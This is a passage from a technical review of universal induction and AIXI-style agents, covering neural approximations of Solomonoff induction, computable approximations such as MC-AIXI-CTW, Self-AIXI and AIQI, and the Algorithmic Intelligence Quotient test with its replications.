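A second experiment used sources for which an efficient algorithm, context tree weighting, calculates the exact Bayes-optimal prediction. In these sources, the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of the bits before it. The largest Transformer and the largest LSTM matched the optimal prediction. This is much stronger evidence than the BrainPhoque result, but it covers a far narrower class of patterns.

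When the team lengthened the sequences from 256 to 1,024 symbols, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. Solomonoff induction would make fewer and fewer corrections as a sequence goes on, so what the Transformers had learned depended on the training length.

### Asking for the program itself

*The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) tests how well language models can compress a sequence by writing the shortest program that prints it. The sequence may be audio, text, DNA or the output of a random program. Running the program shows whether it is correct, and a correct program's length is an upper limit on the sequence's complexity. In the original experiments, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B did poorly on both natural and synthetic data. Smaller models trained for the task did better on synthetic sequences, but most of the gain disappeared on real data. These models date from 2024, so their results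 don't indicate what current models can do.

SuperARC, a test that Alberto Hernández-Espinosa, Hector Zenil and colleagues published in 2025, likewise scores models on finding the rule behind a sequence. Its designers reject compressors such as gzip as yardsticks because they detect statistical repetition but miss rules like the one that generates the digits of π. They reported that their own method, which estimates complexity from the outputs of small programs, beat language models on short binary sequences. This is weak evidence about the language models, because the designers based both the test and the winning method on the same theory.

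The name Solomonoff can also mislead. Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, had GPT-4 propose six rules for each small visual puzzle in a set, and weighted each rule by its accuracy and brevity. Their simplicity score falls linearly from 1 for the shortest rule to 0 for the longest. The longest rule therefore gets no weight even if it is the only one that fits, whereas a universal prior never rules out a hypothesis for being long. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not universal.

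### The machine behind the test programs

Random test programs are drawn from the programs of a particular reference machine, so the tests again depend on which machine somebody chose. BrainPhoque can only count up and down by 1, so it needs nested loops to print the square numbers. A machine with a multiplication instruction would print them with a shorter program, so they would appear more often in its tests.

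Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, picking programs with unequal probabilities has the same effect as picking them by fair coin tosses on some other universal machine. They see this as an advantage, because a designer can favour interesting programs without losing universality. With equal probabilities, only about one BrainPhoque program in 5,000 printed anything irregular, and adjusting the probabilities raised the yield of interesting programs 137-fold. By their theorem, though, that adjustment is equivalent to changing the reference machine, which could change which of two models ranks higher.

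They also concede that universal machines may give little weight to the tasks people care about. Consistent with this, Transformers trained only on BrainPhoque output gained a little accuracy on fifteen standard tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers. An evaluator could at least repeat such a test with a second universal machine and report whether the models' ranking changes.

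### Language models as compressors

Compressing real files requires no test programs, and it has served as a measure of intelligence since 2006, when Hutter set up a prize for whoever compresses a fixed file of Wikipedia text the most. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes the prize's premise as the equivalence of compression and intelligence. The prize counts the size of both the compressed file and the decompressor, because otherwise an entrant could put the whole text into the decompressor and submit a compressed file of one bit.

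Language models look like much better compressors when their own size is not counted. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2024), Grégoire Delétang, Anian Ruoss and colleagues used arithmetic coding to turn Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, into a compressor. It shrank image patches to 43.4% of their original size, against 58.5% for the image format PNG, and speech recordings to 16.4%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. But at two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the test data came to about one gigabyte of each type. Chinchilla would have to compress about 930 gigabytes of images before its savings over PNG equalled its own size.

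Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for models small enough to compress data well even when their parameters count toward the compressed size. They trained Transformers with millions of parameters on 165 gigabytes of text, images or audio, and tested them on new data. Some beat the standard compressors by this measure. For example, one reduced audio to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. Unlike large models, these small ones usually did badly on types of data absent from their training.

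*The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026) sets a different limit on entries: they may use at most 8 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for a model of Chinchilla's size. This makes comparing compressors practical, but it also moves the contest away from Kolmogorov complexity, which places no limit on the memory or time the shortest program can use.

Counting every parameter can overstate a trained network's complexity, because the network usually has a shorter description than its list of parameters. A sender and receiver can both start with the same untrained network and learning algorithm. The sender encodes each piece of data using the network's current predictions, and both sides then train on that piece before the next one arrives, so the sender never has to transmit the parameters. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) shows that the resulting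 code length, plus the length of the learning algorithm, is an upper limit on the data's complexity. Since a learning algorithm can be a short program, this limit is often much lower than one that includes the length of the trained network.

That method counts all the data the network learns from. A model already trained on the web brings outside knowledge to the test, and an evaluator may want to allow this because people bring outside knowledge too. The ideal predictor should then also be given the model's parameters, and its loss on any data will exceed the model's by at most a constant. If the ideal predictor instead starts with no prior information, the comparison mostly measures how much data the model had already trained on.

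### Does pretraining approximate universal compression?

In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) argue that training a language model to predict the next token across diverse tasks implicitly trains it to find short descriptions of its input. The network does in one pass what a Bayesian would do by weighing hypotheses about the task. The paper is a review, so this broad claim rests on earlier theory and experiments, including those with BrainPhoque.

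In theory, a network with the lowest possible log loss on data from a mixture of sources predicts exactly as a Bayesian would with that mixture as a prior. If the sources are random programs whose length, running time and output can grow without limit, that Bayesian predictor is Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the necessary assumptions about what a network can represent and learn "unrealistic", and say that, given them, the conclusion follows "tautologically". The theorem therefore identifies the target of training, but how close a network gets to it has to be measured by experiment.

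The experiments support the Bayesian half of the claim well for simple sources, where the networks matched an exact calculation. They support the universal half much less. The BrainPhoque networks beat a loose limit but transferred only a little to other tasks, and the Transformers among them broke down on longer sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks mimic the universality of Solomonoff induction. Language models learn from human writing, so they approximate a prior over what people write. That prior may be more useful than a universal one, but skill at predicting text is not in itself evidence of skill at predicting the output of arbitrary programs.

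*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Sterkenburg's conclusion that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties. Li and Teng show, however, that an approximation can still perform well on average. They prove that if a predictor's log loss on the training mixture is at most η bits above the ideal's, then its extra squared error, averaged over the mixture, is at most of the order of η.

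A predictor whose average loss is close to the ideal's may still do much worse in particular environments. In Li and Teng's example, the opening of a sequence has probability q under the mixture. The predictor agrees with the ideal everywhere except after that opening, where it guesses at random for the next η/q symbols. If η is a thousandth of a bit and q is 2^(−20), about one in a million, it guesses at random 1,048 times in a row. The average loss over the mixture rises by no more than a thousandth of a bit, too little to notice in training. Li and Teng prove that in the worst case the extra error is of the order of η · 2^K, where K is the environment's complexity, and that infinitely many environments reach it.

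For the full universal prior and endless sequences, no computable predictor has a finite η. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence on which its errors never stop accumulating, whereas a finite η would make their total finite under Li and Teng's bound. The theorem can therefore describe real networks only over a limited number of symbols or a restricted set of programs. Even then, measuring η requires the ideal's own loss, which is known for sources like those in the context-tree experiment but not for BrainPhoque. Li and Teng conclude that, even without knowing η, developers can protect rare but important tasks by adding synthetic examples of them to the training data. This raises the tasks' weight and so lowers the worst error that is possible when the training shortfall is small.

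## Computable approximations of AIXI

AIXI weighs every program that fits its history and plans over every possible future, so a computable version has to restrict at least one of these. AIXItl limits the length and running time of the policies it considers. Speed priors penalise slow programs. MC-AIXI-CTW replaces programs with simple statistical trees and full planning with sampling. Two later agents, Self-AIXI and AIQI, replace planning with prediction. Both are uncomputable in their general form, but researchers have run computable versions on small tasks.

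### AIXItl

The obvious way to make AIXI computable is to keep its planning and limit the universal prior to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps. Hutter considered this in 2003 and found the result uninteresting. The agent would outperform any chess program that searches every line of play by brute force, but such programs play very badly in any reasonable time.

AIXItl searches through policies instead. Each candidate is a program that outputs an action in every cycle, together with a rating, which is an estimate of the reward it will collect from then on. Since a bad program could output a high rating, Hutter admits only programs with a proof that their rating never exceeds their expected reward under the universal prior. The algorithm has four steps:

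1. Write out every string of a chosen length l_P, check which ones are valid proofs of this kind, and keep the programs they are about.
2. Discard programs longer than l bits.
3. Run each remaining program for up to t steps. If it has not finished, set its rating to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest rating, observe the result, and return to step 3.

Such proofs exist even though nobody can compute the expected reward exactly, because a program can approximate it from below. If a program counts only the reward it has found so far, its rating cannot be too high.

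Hutter proves that AIXItl's rating is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. However, a program's rating may differ from the reward it would earn. If one program would earn 0.9 but can justify a rating of only 0.1, and another would earn 0.2 and can justify a rating of 0.2, AIXItl follows the second. AIXItl may also switch programs between cycles, so one program may have to continue a plan that another started. Hutter expects AIXItl to approach AIXI "in some sense" as the limits grow, but he does not prove it. On the machine that Leike designed, AIXItl rejects every program.

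Each cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. With l = 100, there are up to 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) programs to run. If each one gets 1,000 steps on a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second, a single action takes about 40 million years. A 100-bit program is only about twelve characters of text, less than half the length of the line of C that prints a thousand 9s, and every ten extra bits multiply the time by about a thousand. Checking the proofs takes even longer, on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. AIXItl therefore shows that an explicit algorithm could match any short, fast program whose actions can be justified, but it is not a practical way to find such a program.

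### Speed priors

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first speed prior in 2002, to make universal prediction computable by giving slow programs less weight. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed his version and introduced a simpler one:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. Doubling a program's running time costs it as much weight as adding one bit to its length. A 30-bit program that takes 2^20 steps (about a million) has the same weight as a 40-bit program that takes 2^10 steps (about a thousand). Under Solomonoff's prior, the shorter program would have 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. Schmidhuber's version has a similar formula, but each extra bit of length divides the weight by four.

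Dividing by t makes the prior computable because it ensures that slow programs add only a little, which Solomonoff's prior does not. Together, all the programs that need more than T steps to print x add at most 1/T. A program longer than T bits takes more than T steps just to read, so only finitely many programs remain to be checked, and the error from leaving out the rest is at most 1/T.

The calculation is still impractically slow. An n-bit string's weight can be as low as about 2^(−n), so T must exceed 2^n to keep the error relatively small, and there are about 2^T programs to run. For a ten-bit string, that is more than 2^1,000 programs. Schmidhuber's version is faster because its leftover weight shrinks more quickly. Filan and colleagues give a method for computing it in on the order of 2^(2n) steps, ignoring slower-growing factors. A 50-bit string therefore takes about 2^100 steps,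 which is about the number of programs AIXItl has at l = 100.

No algorithm can compute either prior in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, so neither can be made practical in general. If an algorithm could do this, a fast program could make the prior's predictions wrong, as with any computable predictor, by always outputting the symbol with the lower predicted probability. That would contradict a proof by Filan and colleagues that both priors make very few mistakes on any sequence that a fast program generates.

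On a deterministic sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time, the number of mistakes a speed prior makes in predicting the first n symbols grows at most in proportion to log n, whereas for Solomonoff induction it stays below a fixed limit. For noisy sources, Filan and colleagues prove a similar result for their own speed prior, provided that a program can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time. They suspect that this result fails for Schmidhuber's speed prior.

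*The New AI* describes an agent that uses Schmidhuber's prior in place of AIXI's. Its predictions converge to the true probabilities in any environment to which the prior gives enough weight. The change makes AIXI computable, but the agent is still unusable because it has to plan over every possible future.

### One decision by MC-AIXI-CTW

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) simplifies AIXI's planning and prediction enough to run the agent on a workstation. The agent plans by random sampling, the "Monte Carlo" of the title, and predicts with an algorithm called context tree weighting (CTW).

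A context tree predicts the next bit from the few bits before it. One tree might use the last two bits, while another uses only the last. The agent estimates the probability of a 1 in each context by counting. If it has seen three 1s and one 0 in some context, it estimates the probability that the next bit is 1 as (3 + ½)/(4 + 1) = 0.7. Context tree weighting averages the predictions of all trees up to a chosen depth D and gives smaller trees more weight, as AIXI does with shorter programs. Averaging the trees one by one would take about 2^(2^D) steps, but the algorithm computes the exact average in a number of steps proportional to D.

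One of the test games was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a weakness. After winning a round with rock, the opponent plays rock again, and otherwise it chooses at random. Each round takes up six bits of history: two for the agent's action, two for the opponent's move and two for the reward. The trees look back 32 bits, or just over five rounds. While learning, the agent makes each decision as follows:

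1. It simulates a possible future, starting from the present. At each of its own moves, it picks the action with the highest sum of two numbers: the average reward in earlier simulations and a bonus for actions it has tried less often. With typical settings, an action that averaged 0.6 in 90 simulations gets a bonus of about 0.23, and one that averaged 0.5 in ten gets about 0.68, so it tries the second one next.
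2. It samples the opponent's move and the reward from the context trees, one bit at a time. The trees learn from the simulated rounds too, and the agent undoes those changes afterwards.
3. When a simulation reaches a situation that is new to the search, the agent picks random actions until it is four rounds ahead. It then uses the total reward to update the averages along the path.
4. After 500 simulations, it plays the action with the highest average. Sometimes it plays a random action instead, to explore.
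5. It observes the opponent's real move and its own reward, and updates the trees.

Good play takes some planning, because the agent must let the opponent win with rock before it can beat the repeated rock with paper. While the opponent chooses at random, every action has an expected reward of 0, so the agent loses nothing on average by playing scissors until it meets rock. This takes three rounds on average, and the agent then wins the next round with certainty. The best possible average reward is therefore 0.25 per round, which MC-AIXI-CTW achieved.

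### Results from 2009 and 2010

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems. The table shows how much experience and search the agent needed for near-optimal play, and the average reward it then earned per cycle.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Cycles of experience | Search time per decision | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | Find the right one of four cells without seeing its position | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
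| Cheese maze | Find cheese in a maze where some cells look the same | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | Listen for a tiger, then open the other door | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | The same, but stand up before opening a door | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4×4 grid | Reach a corner without seeing its position | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
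| Biased rock-paper-scissors | Exploit the repeated rock | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | Play a three-card poker game against an expert strategy | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

In Kuhn poker, the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056, and the agent's score matches this after rounding. But the agent took five million cycles to learn a game with three cards and two actions.

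Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two other agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, which also build models of an unknown environment from experience. MC-AIXI-CTW did at least as well as both on every task. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and could not play tic-tac-toe in reasonable time, because it must consider all 19,683 possible observations in each cycle. U-Tree did well on most tasks but became too slow for long runs. Veness and colleagues wrote their own versions of both algorithms, and U-Tree had no public reference version to check against, so this comparison is less reliable than the comparison with known optimal scores.

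Veness and colleagues also replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that tries each action and then plays at random. This made little difference on most tasks. In Extended Tiger, however, the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97, because the agent has to listen while sitting and then stand up before it can open a door. They concluded that an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead on most of their tasks.

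The largest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The game has about 10^60 states. With four possible actions and 65,536 possible observations per round, there are about 5 × 10^21 possible futures over four rounds, even without counting rewards. While learning, the agent sampled 500 of these per decision. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Nobody knows the best possible score for this version.

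The guarantees hold only for environments that context trees can describe. If a set of trees within the depth limit generates the observations and rewards, the agent's estimate of any fixed policy's value becomes accurate on average. If the environment also depends only on a fixed number of recent rounds and the agent can recover from every mistake, its average reward should approach the optimum over a long enough life. Veness and colleagues admit their argument for this second result is not completely rigorous. The argument also assumes the agent plans for the rest of its life, whereas the real agent looked 2 to 12 rounds ahead and had to explore by acting at random. They did not expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

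### Self-AIXI

In an early experiment, Veness and colleagues trained context trees to predict which actions the search usually chose, then used those predictions instead of random actions in the simulations. This improved the agent's play in the cheese maze. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) took the idea much further with Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own behaviour instead of planning it.

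Self-AIXI has two Bayesian mixtures, one over environments and one over policies. It uses the policy mixture to predict its own future actions, treating its past actions as data about which policy it is following. For each available action, it estimates the reward from taking that action now and then behaving as predicted, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. This action may be slightly better than the one the policy mixture predicted, so the mixture learns from it and the next estimate starts from a better policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning is similar, because people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

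Because Self-AIXI learns from its own actions, it can get stuck with a worse option. Suppose a button gives a reward of 0.6, and a door leads to a room with two levers, one that gives 1 and one that gives 0. AIXI, knowing this, goes through the door and pulls the better lever. If Self-AIXI predicts that it would pull a lever at random, it values the door at 0.5 and presses the button. It never enters the room, so it never learns that it would have chosen the better lever.

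Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's shrinks to zero, assuming that Self-AIXI's shortfall from the best possible value is not much larger after actions it does not take than after those it does. They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition apart from some exotic exceptions. Kim and Lee describe the assumptions in the proof as unjustified and remove the need for this one by making the agent take a random action at a small fixed rate. The agent's value then eventually comes within a margin of the best possible value that depends on that rate.

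*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that the proof by Catt and colleagues also requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be among the policies it considers. This is hard to arrange because the policy depends on the whole mixture. Reflective oracles, a device from the theory of agents that reason about each other, make it possible.

Catt and colleagues also compared computable versions of Self-AIXI and AIXI, both of which used context trees. Self-AIXI did better in three environments and equally well in two.

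### AIQI

Kim and Lee's AIQI drops the model of the environment as well. It predicts each action's return, which is the total discounted reward over the next H rounds. Compress and Control, an earlier agent that Veness and others published in 2015, also predicted returns, but its theory covered only environments whose state the agent can see completely.

AIQI learns the return of an action only H rounds later. It therefore inserts returns into its history only once every N rounds, where N is at least H, and uses N predictors in rotation.

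Kim and Lee's guarantee, that AIQI's value eventually stays within a chosen margin ε of the best possible, depends on the settings. With a discount of γ = 0.95 and a margin of 0.1, their theorem asks for:

- random actions in at most one step in 2,000;
- returns divided into at least 2,000 levels;
- predictions that cover 149 rounds;
- at least 226 rounds between the returns in the history, and so at least 226 predictors.

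The theorem does not specify how long AIQI takes to get within the margin. It also requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the true prospects of its own policy. Reflective oracles can meet this condition, but they are not computable.

Without a model of the environment, AIQI can misjudge the value of a move when it learns by watching another player. One of Kim and Lee's proofs uses a game like this one, with the numbers simplified here. A player who makes move 1 twice in a row gets a reward of 1, a player who starts with move 1 and then makes another move gets nothing, and a player who starts with any other move gets 0.2. Suppose that the player AIQI watches, after starting with move 1, repeats it only 10% of the time. AIQI learns that starting with move 1 is worth 0.1, so it avoids that move. An agent with a model of the game could work out that making move 1 twice is worth 1.

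Kim and Lee tested a version of AIQI with context trees against MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid. AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time on all three, mainly because it does no search. But they stopped MC-AIXI-CTW after 10,000 cycles and gave it at most 200 simulations per decision. MC-AIXI-CTW had previously needed five million cycles to master Kuhn poker, so the results show that AIQI is faster but do not show which agent eventually plays better. The experiments also do not test the theorem, which requires N to be greater than H, because they set the two equal.

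### How the approximations compare

| Agent | Hypothesis class | Planning | Guarantee | Largest task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXItl | Policies of up to l bits and t steps with a proof about their ratings | Leaves it to the policies | Its rating is at least as high as that of any policy in the class | None |
| AIXI with a speed prior | All programs, with less weight for slow ones | Full | Predictions converge if the prior gives the environment enough weight | None |
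| MC-AIXI-CTW | Context trees of limited depth | Sampled search, 2 to 12 rounds ahead in the tests | Near-optimal average reward in the long run, in simple environments without traps; proof incomplete | Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent; partial success in Pac-Man |
| Self-AIXI | Environments, and policies that include its own | One step | Value approaches AIXI's, under an extra assumption | Small test environments |
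| AIQI | Predictors of returns | None | Value eventually within ε of the best possible, if the hypotheses include the truth | Small games, with more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time |

### Are these really approximations?

In mathematics, an approximation usually comes with a limit on its error, or at least a proof that the error shrinks with more computation. For the planning half of MC-AIXI-CTW, there is a proof that the chosen action converges to the best one for its model and planning horizon as the number of simulations grows.

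The learning half does not approximate AIXI in this sense. Suppose an environment gives a reward only in rounds whose number is prime. A short program describes this environment, so AIXI would soon predict the rewards well. No context tree of limited depth can predict them all, even with more data or computing time, because the gaps between primes can be longer than any fixed stretch of history. Catt and colleagues list MC-AIXI-CTW as both practical and Bayes optimal, but it can be Bayes optimal only for a prior over context trees and with unlimited search.

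Self-AIXI and AIQI approach ideal performance in the limit, but the proofs apply to their uncomputable forms. Nobody has bounded how far the versions that people have run are from AIXI. Researchers have scored MC-AIXI-CTW on randomly sampled programs, but those scores rank it against other agents without showing how far it is from the ideal.

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) compares AIXI with minimax, the rule that a perfect chess player would follow. Chess programs approximate minimax by searching a limited number of moves ahead, and nobody knows how far their play is from perfect in most positions. The comparison supports using "approximation" loosely, to mean a design guided by an ideal. But a chess programmer can check a program against perfect play in endgames with few pieces, whereas AIXI has no comparable cases in which someone can calculate the exact answer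 under the full universal prior. Hutter calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". MC-AIXI-CTW would be more accurately described as a scaled-down AIXI, because it applies the same formula to a much smaller set of hypotheses.

### Theory or engineering?

The strongest AI systems today are large neural networks, and they don't use any of the algorithms in the table. The main components of MC-AIXI-CTW also came from outside the theory. Context tree weighting was developed for data compression in 1995, and the search method, from 2006, was already successful in computer Go.

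In several cases, the theory came after the practice. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero train a network to predict the moves their search will choose. Catt and colleagues write that the motivation for this technique was purely heuristic, and they offer Self-AIXI as a theoretical account of why it works. Engineers had also been using reinforcement learning without a model of the environment since the 1980s, decades before Kim and Lee proved that a universal agent could work without one.

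The theory may still have had an indirect influence through people. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, and David Silver, who co-wrote the MC-AIXI-CTW paper, later led the work on AlphaGo. Both aimed to build one agent that could learn many tasks, but this doesn't show that AIXI's equations contributed to the designs. The argument that pretraining approximates universal compression is also an explanation of a method that engineers had already developed.

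## Scoring real agents on randomly sampled programs

Nobody can add up an agent's value in every computable environment, but running the agent in a random sample of them gives an estimate. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Shane Legg and Joel Veness used this idea to turn the Legg-Hutter score into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). MC-AIXI-CTW scored highest of the six agents they tested when it had enough time to learn. The sampling works well, but it is less clear that the scores measure intelligence.

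### Sampling instead of weighting

The Legg-Hutter score multiplies an agent's value in each environment by 2^(−K), and nobody can compute K. Legg and Veness avoid having to by drawing programs at random, with one coin toss per bit, so each extra bit halves a program's chance of coming up. In 10,000 draws, a given 5-bit program should appear about 312 times and a given 10-bit program about 10 times. A plain average therefore favours short programs without any explicit weights:

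AIQ(π) = (1/N) Σ V(π, pᵢ), summed over the N sampled programs,

where V(π, pᵢ) is the reward that agent π collects in one run of program pᵢ.

Every program that produces an environment counts towards the environment's weight, so testers don't have to find the shortest one. Finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-test, an earlier test based on sequences, required running more than two trillion programs. But an AIQ tester knows only the length of one program for each environment, not the environment's complexity.

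Legg and Hutter's definition requires each program to keep its total reward within 1, but there is no practical way to check that a random program does. Discounting would keep the total finite, but it gives the least weight to the later rounds, when the agent has learned the most. Legg and Veness instead run every episode for a fixed number of rounds and count all rewards equally.

### From random symbols to an environment

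The programs are in BF, a language much like BrainPhoque but with an extra instruction for reading input. Legg and Veness added another that writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance. The test then works as follows:

1. Pick symbols at random until the end marker comes up. Delete pointless code, and discard any program that never reads or never writes.
2. Use the program's first bit to decide whether to reverse the sign of every reward.
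3. In each round, put the agent's latest action and its earlier ones on the input tape, and run the program.
4. Take the first output symbol as the reward, scaled to lie between −100 and 100, and the next as the observation. Stop the program if it tries to write more.
5. Discard the program if it needs more than 1,000 steps in any round.

About 90% of programs stay within the step limit, which the halting problem makes necessary.

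One of the simplest environments is `,..#`, which reads the agent's action, writes it twice and ends. With the usual five symbols, 0 to 4, action 4 earns a reward of 100 and action 0 earns −100. If the reward's sign is reversed, action 0 is best. The agent has to find out which version it is in, and an agent that acts at random averages 0 in both. A program can also ignore the action and always give 100, but its sign-reversed version always gives −100, so every agent averages 0 over the pair.

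### Reducing the sampling error

The error of a random sample shrinks with the square root of its size, so halving the error takes four times as many programs. Legg and Veness used three statistical methods to get more precision from each run.

They ran every program twice, once with the sign of its rewards flipped, so that lucky and unlucky rewards would partly cancel. This greatly reduced the work needed to score the random agent, but usually saved less than a third of the work for the others. When comparing two agents, they ran both on the same programs, so that neither would score higher because its sample was easier.

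The third method, stratified sampling, groups programs by length and by the symbols they contain, then assigns more runs to the groups where results vary most. For example, an agent's results might have a standard deviation of 10 on 80% of programs and 80 on the other 20%. The best split assigns runs in proportion to each group's share times its standard deviation. That gives 0.8 × 10 = 8 and 0.2 × 80 = 16, so the smaller group gets two-thirds of the runs. The final average still weights the groups at 80% and 20%. For the same precision, this takes fewer than half as many runs as splitting them 80 to 20. In the real test, stratified sampling made the estimate about four times as efficient. Programs of up to ten symbols made up almost 40% of the distribution but got only 20% of the runs.

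### The first scores

Five of the six agents can be ordered from simplest to most sophisticated. Random chooses actions at random. Freq picks the action with the best average reward so far and ignores observations. Q(0) is basic Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. Q(λ) also passes each reward back to earlier actions, and HLQ(λ) does this while adjusting its learning rate automatically. The sixth is MC-AIXI-CTW.

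Legg and Veness searched for each agent's best settings, then scored every agent except the much slower MC-AIXI-CTW on 10,000 programs. In episodes of 100,000 rounds, the order from lowest to highest was Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI-CTW. All the learning agents scored lower in shorter episodes because they had less time to learn. MC-AIXI-CTW also lost its lead, while the order of the other agents stayed the same. Attempts to modify MC-AIXI-CTW to do equally well in short episodes failed.

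In episodes of 50,000 rounds, more simulations per decision consistently raised MC-AIXI-CTW's score. Deeper context trees seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8, though the error bars were too wide to be sure.

Legg and Veness concluded that the scores "behaved sensibly" because agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher. This is good evidence that the sampling works but weak evidence that the score measures intelligence. Each agent from Freq to HLQ(λ) refines the one before it, so almost any test of learning should rank them in that order. MC-AIXI-CTW is the only agent with a fundamentally different design and the only one whose rank depended on episode length.

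### Reproducing the test

Ondřej Vadinský repeated the experiments with newly sampled programs. His *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (2016) reports how far the new scores were from the original ones, with confidence intervals of about ±0.7 points (±1.8 for MC-AIXI-CTW).

| Agent | Difference in episodes of 1,000 rounds | Difference in episodes of 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 | −1.0 |
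| Q(0) | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| MC-AIXI-CTW | +3.5 | −4.3 |

The agents' best scores came in the same order as before. For four of them, the scores from two independent samples of random programs agreed to within about a point on a scale from −100 to 100, so the sampling error is small. The larger differences for MC-AIXI-CTW may come from its settings, because the original ones are unknown.

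Vadinský tried 840 combinations of settings for MC-AIXI-CTW. In episodes of 100,000 rounds, average scores for different groups of settings ranged from about 27 to 52. He noted that settings often made a pronounced difference, while the gaps between agents were smaller. A published AIQ therefore depends partly on how hard somebody looked for good settings. In the most successful group, trees of depth 8 averaged 51.9, and trees of depth 16 or 32 averaged 50.0. Legg and Veness had wondered whether deeper trees would do better in longer episodes, but they did not when the length was doubled to 100,000 rounds.

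The evidence on the choice of reference machine is less reassuring. Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols from 2 to 20, lengthened the observations, swapped the order of observation and reward, and raised the step limit. They found no qualitative change in the results. But every machine they tested was a version of BF, which they called "the first and only reference machine that we tried". A second language could change the weights far more, and proofs show that a badly chosen machine can reverse rankings.

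Vadinský found that changing the number of symbols alone changed the agents' ranking. Most scores fell as the number of possible actions grew. MC-AIXI-CTW's fell especially far, while Freq's did not fall. He suggested that the agents' settings might suit the five-symbol version too closely. If so, new settings for each version might restore the ranking, but a test of general ability should not need them. Longer observations had less effect, though MC-AIXI-CTW again changed rank.

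*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018), the published account of the replication, judges the test reliable overall, but adds that it depends on the reference machine and may not be complex enough, since the differences between agents are small. *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) still considers it the most suitable candidate for a practical test of machine intelligence.

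On some of the sampled programs, every agent averages about 0, either because the reward depends only on chance or because a random symbol overwrites the agent's action before it has any effect. No agent can therefore reach 100 overall. Since the highest achievable score is unknown, a score of 52 does not show how far MC-AIXI-CTW is from the best possible agent.

*Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) extended the test to neural networks, comparing Q-learning with two deep reinforcement learning methods, VPG and PPO. VPG and PPO scored lower than Q-learning at first, and PPO learned faster than VPG, but with enough training all three reached similar maximum scores. The methods may be equally capable on these tasks, or the programs may be too simple to reveal a difference.

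In principle, a language model could also be tested this way, because actions, observations and rewards are easy to write as text. But 10,000 programs with 100,000 rounds each require a billion actions. At one second per action, that would take about 32 years, though the work could be divided among many copies of the model. Episodes of 1,000 rounds would take a hundredth of that time, but MC-AIXI-CTW's results show that short episodes can produce a different ranking.

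### A test that adapts to the agent

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, had already argued against sampling environments by the 2^(−K) rule. They estimated that the 16 or so simplest environments would get about 95% of the weight, leaving 5% for the rest, which are more interesting. The AIQ was less skewed toward simple environments, since more than 60% of its programs had over ten symbols. Legg and Veness could not understand many of the environments whose programs had 30 symbols.

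However, a long program does not guarantee a hard environment. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment in which a single sequence of n actions opens a complicated region and every other sequence leads somewhere simple. If there are two actions to choose from at each step, an agent acting at random has a 1 in 2^n chance of finding the complicated region.

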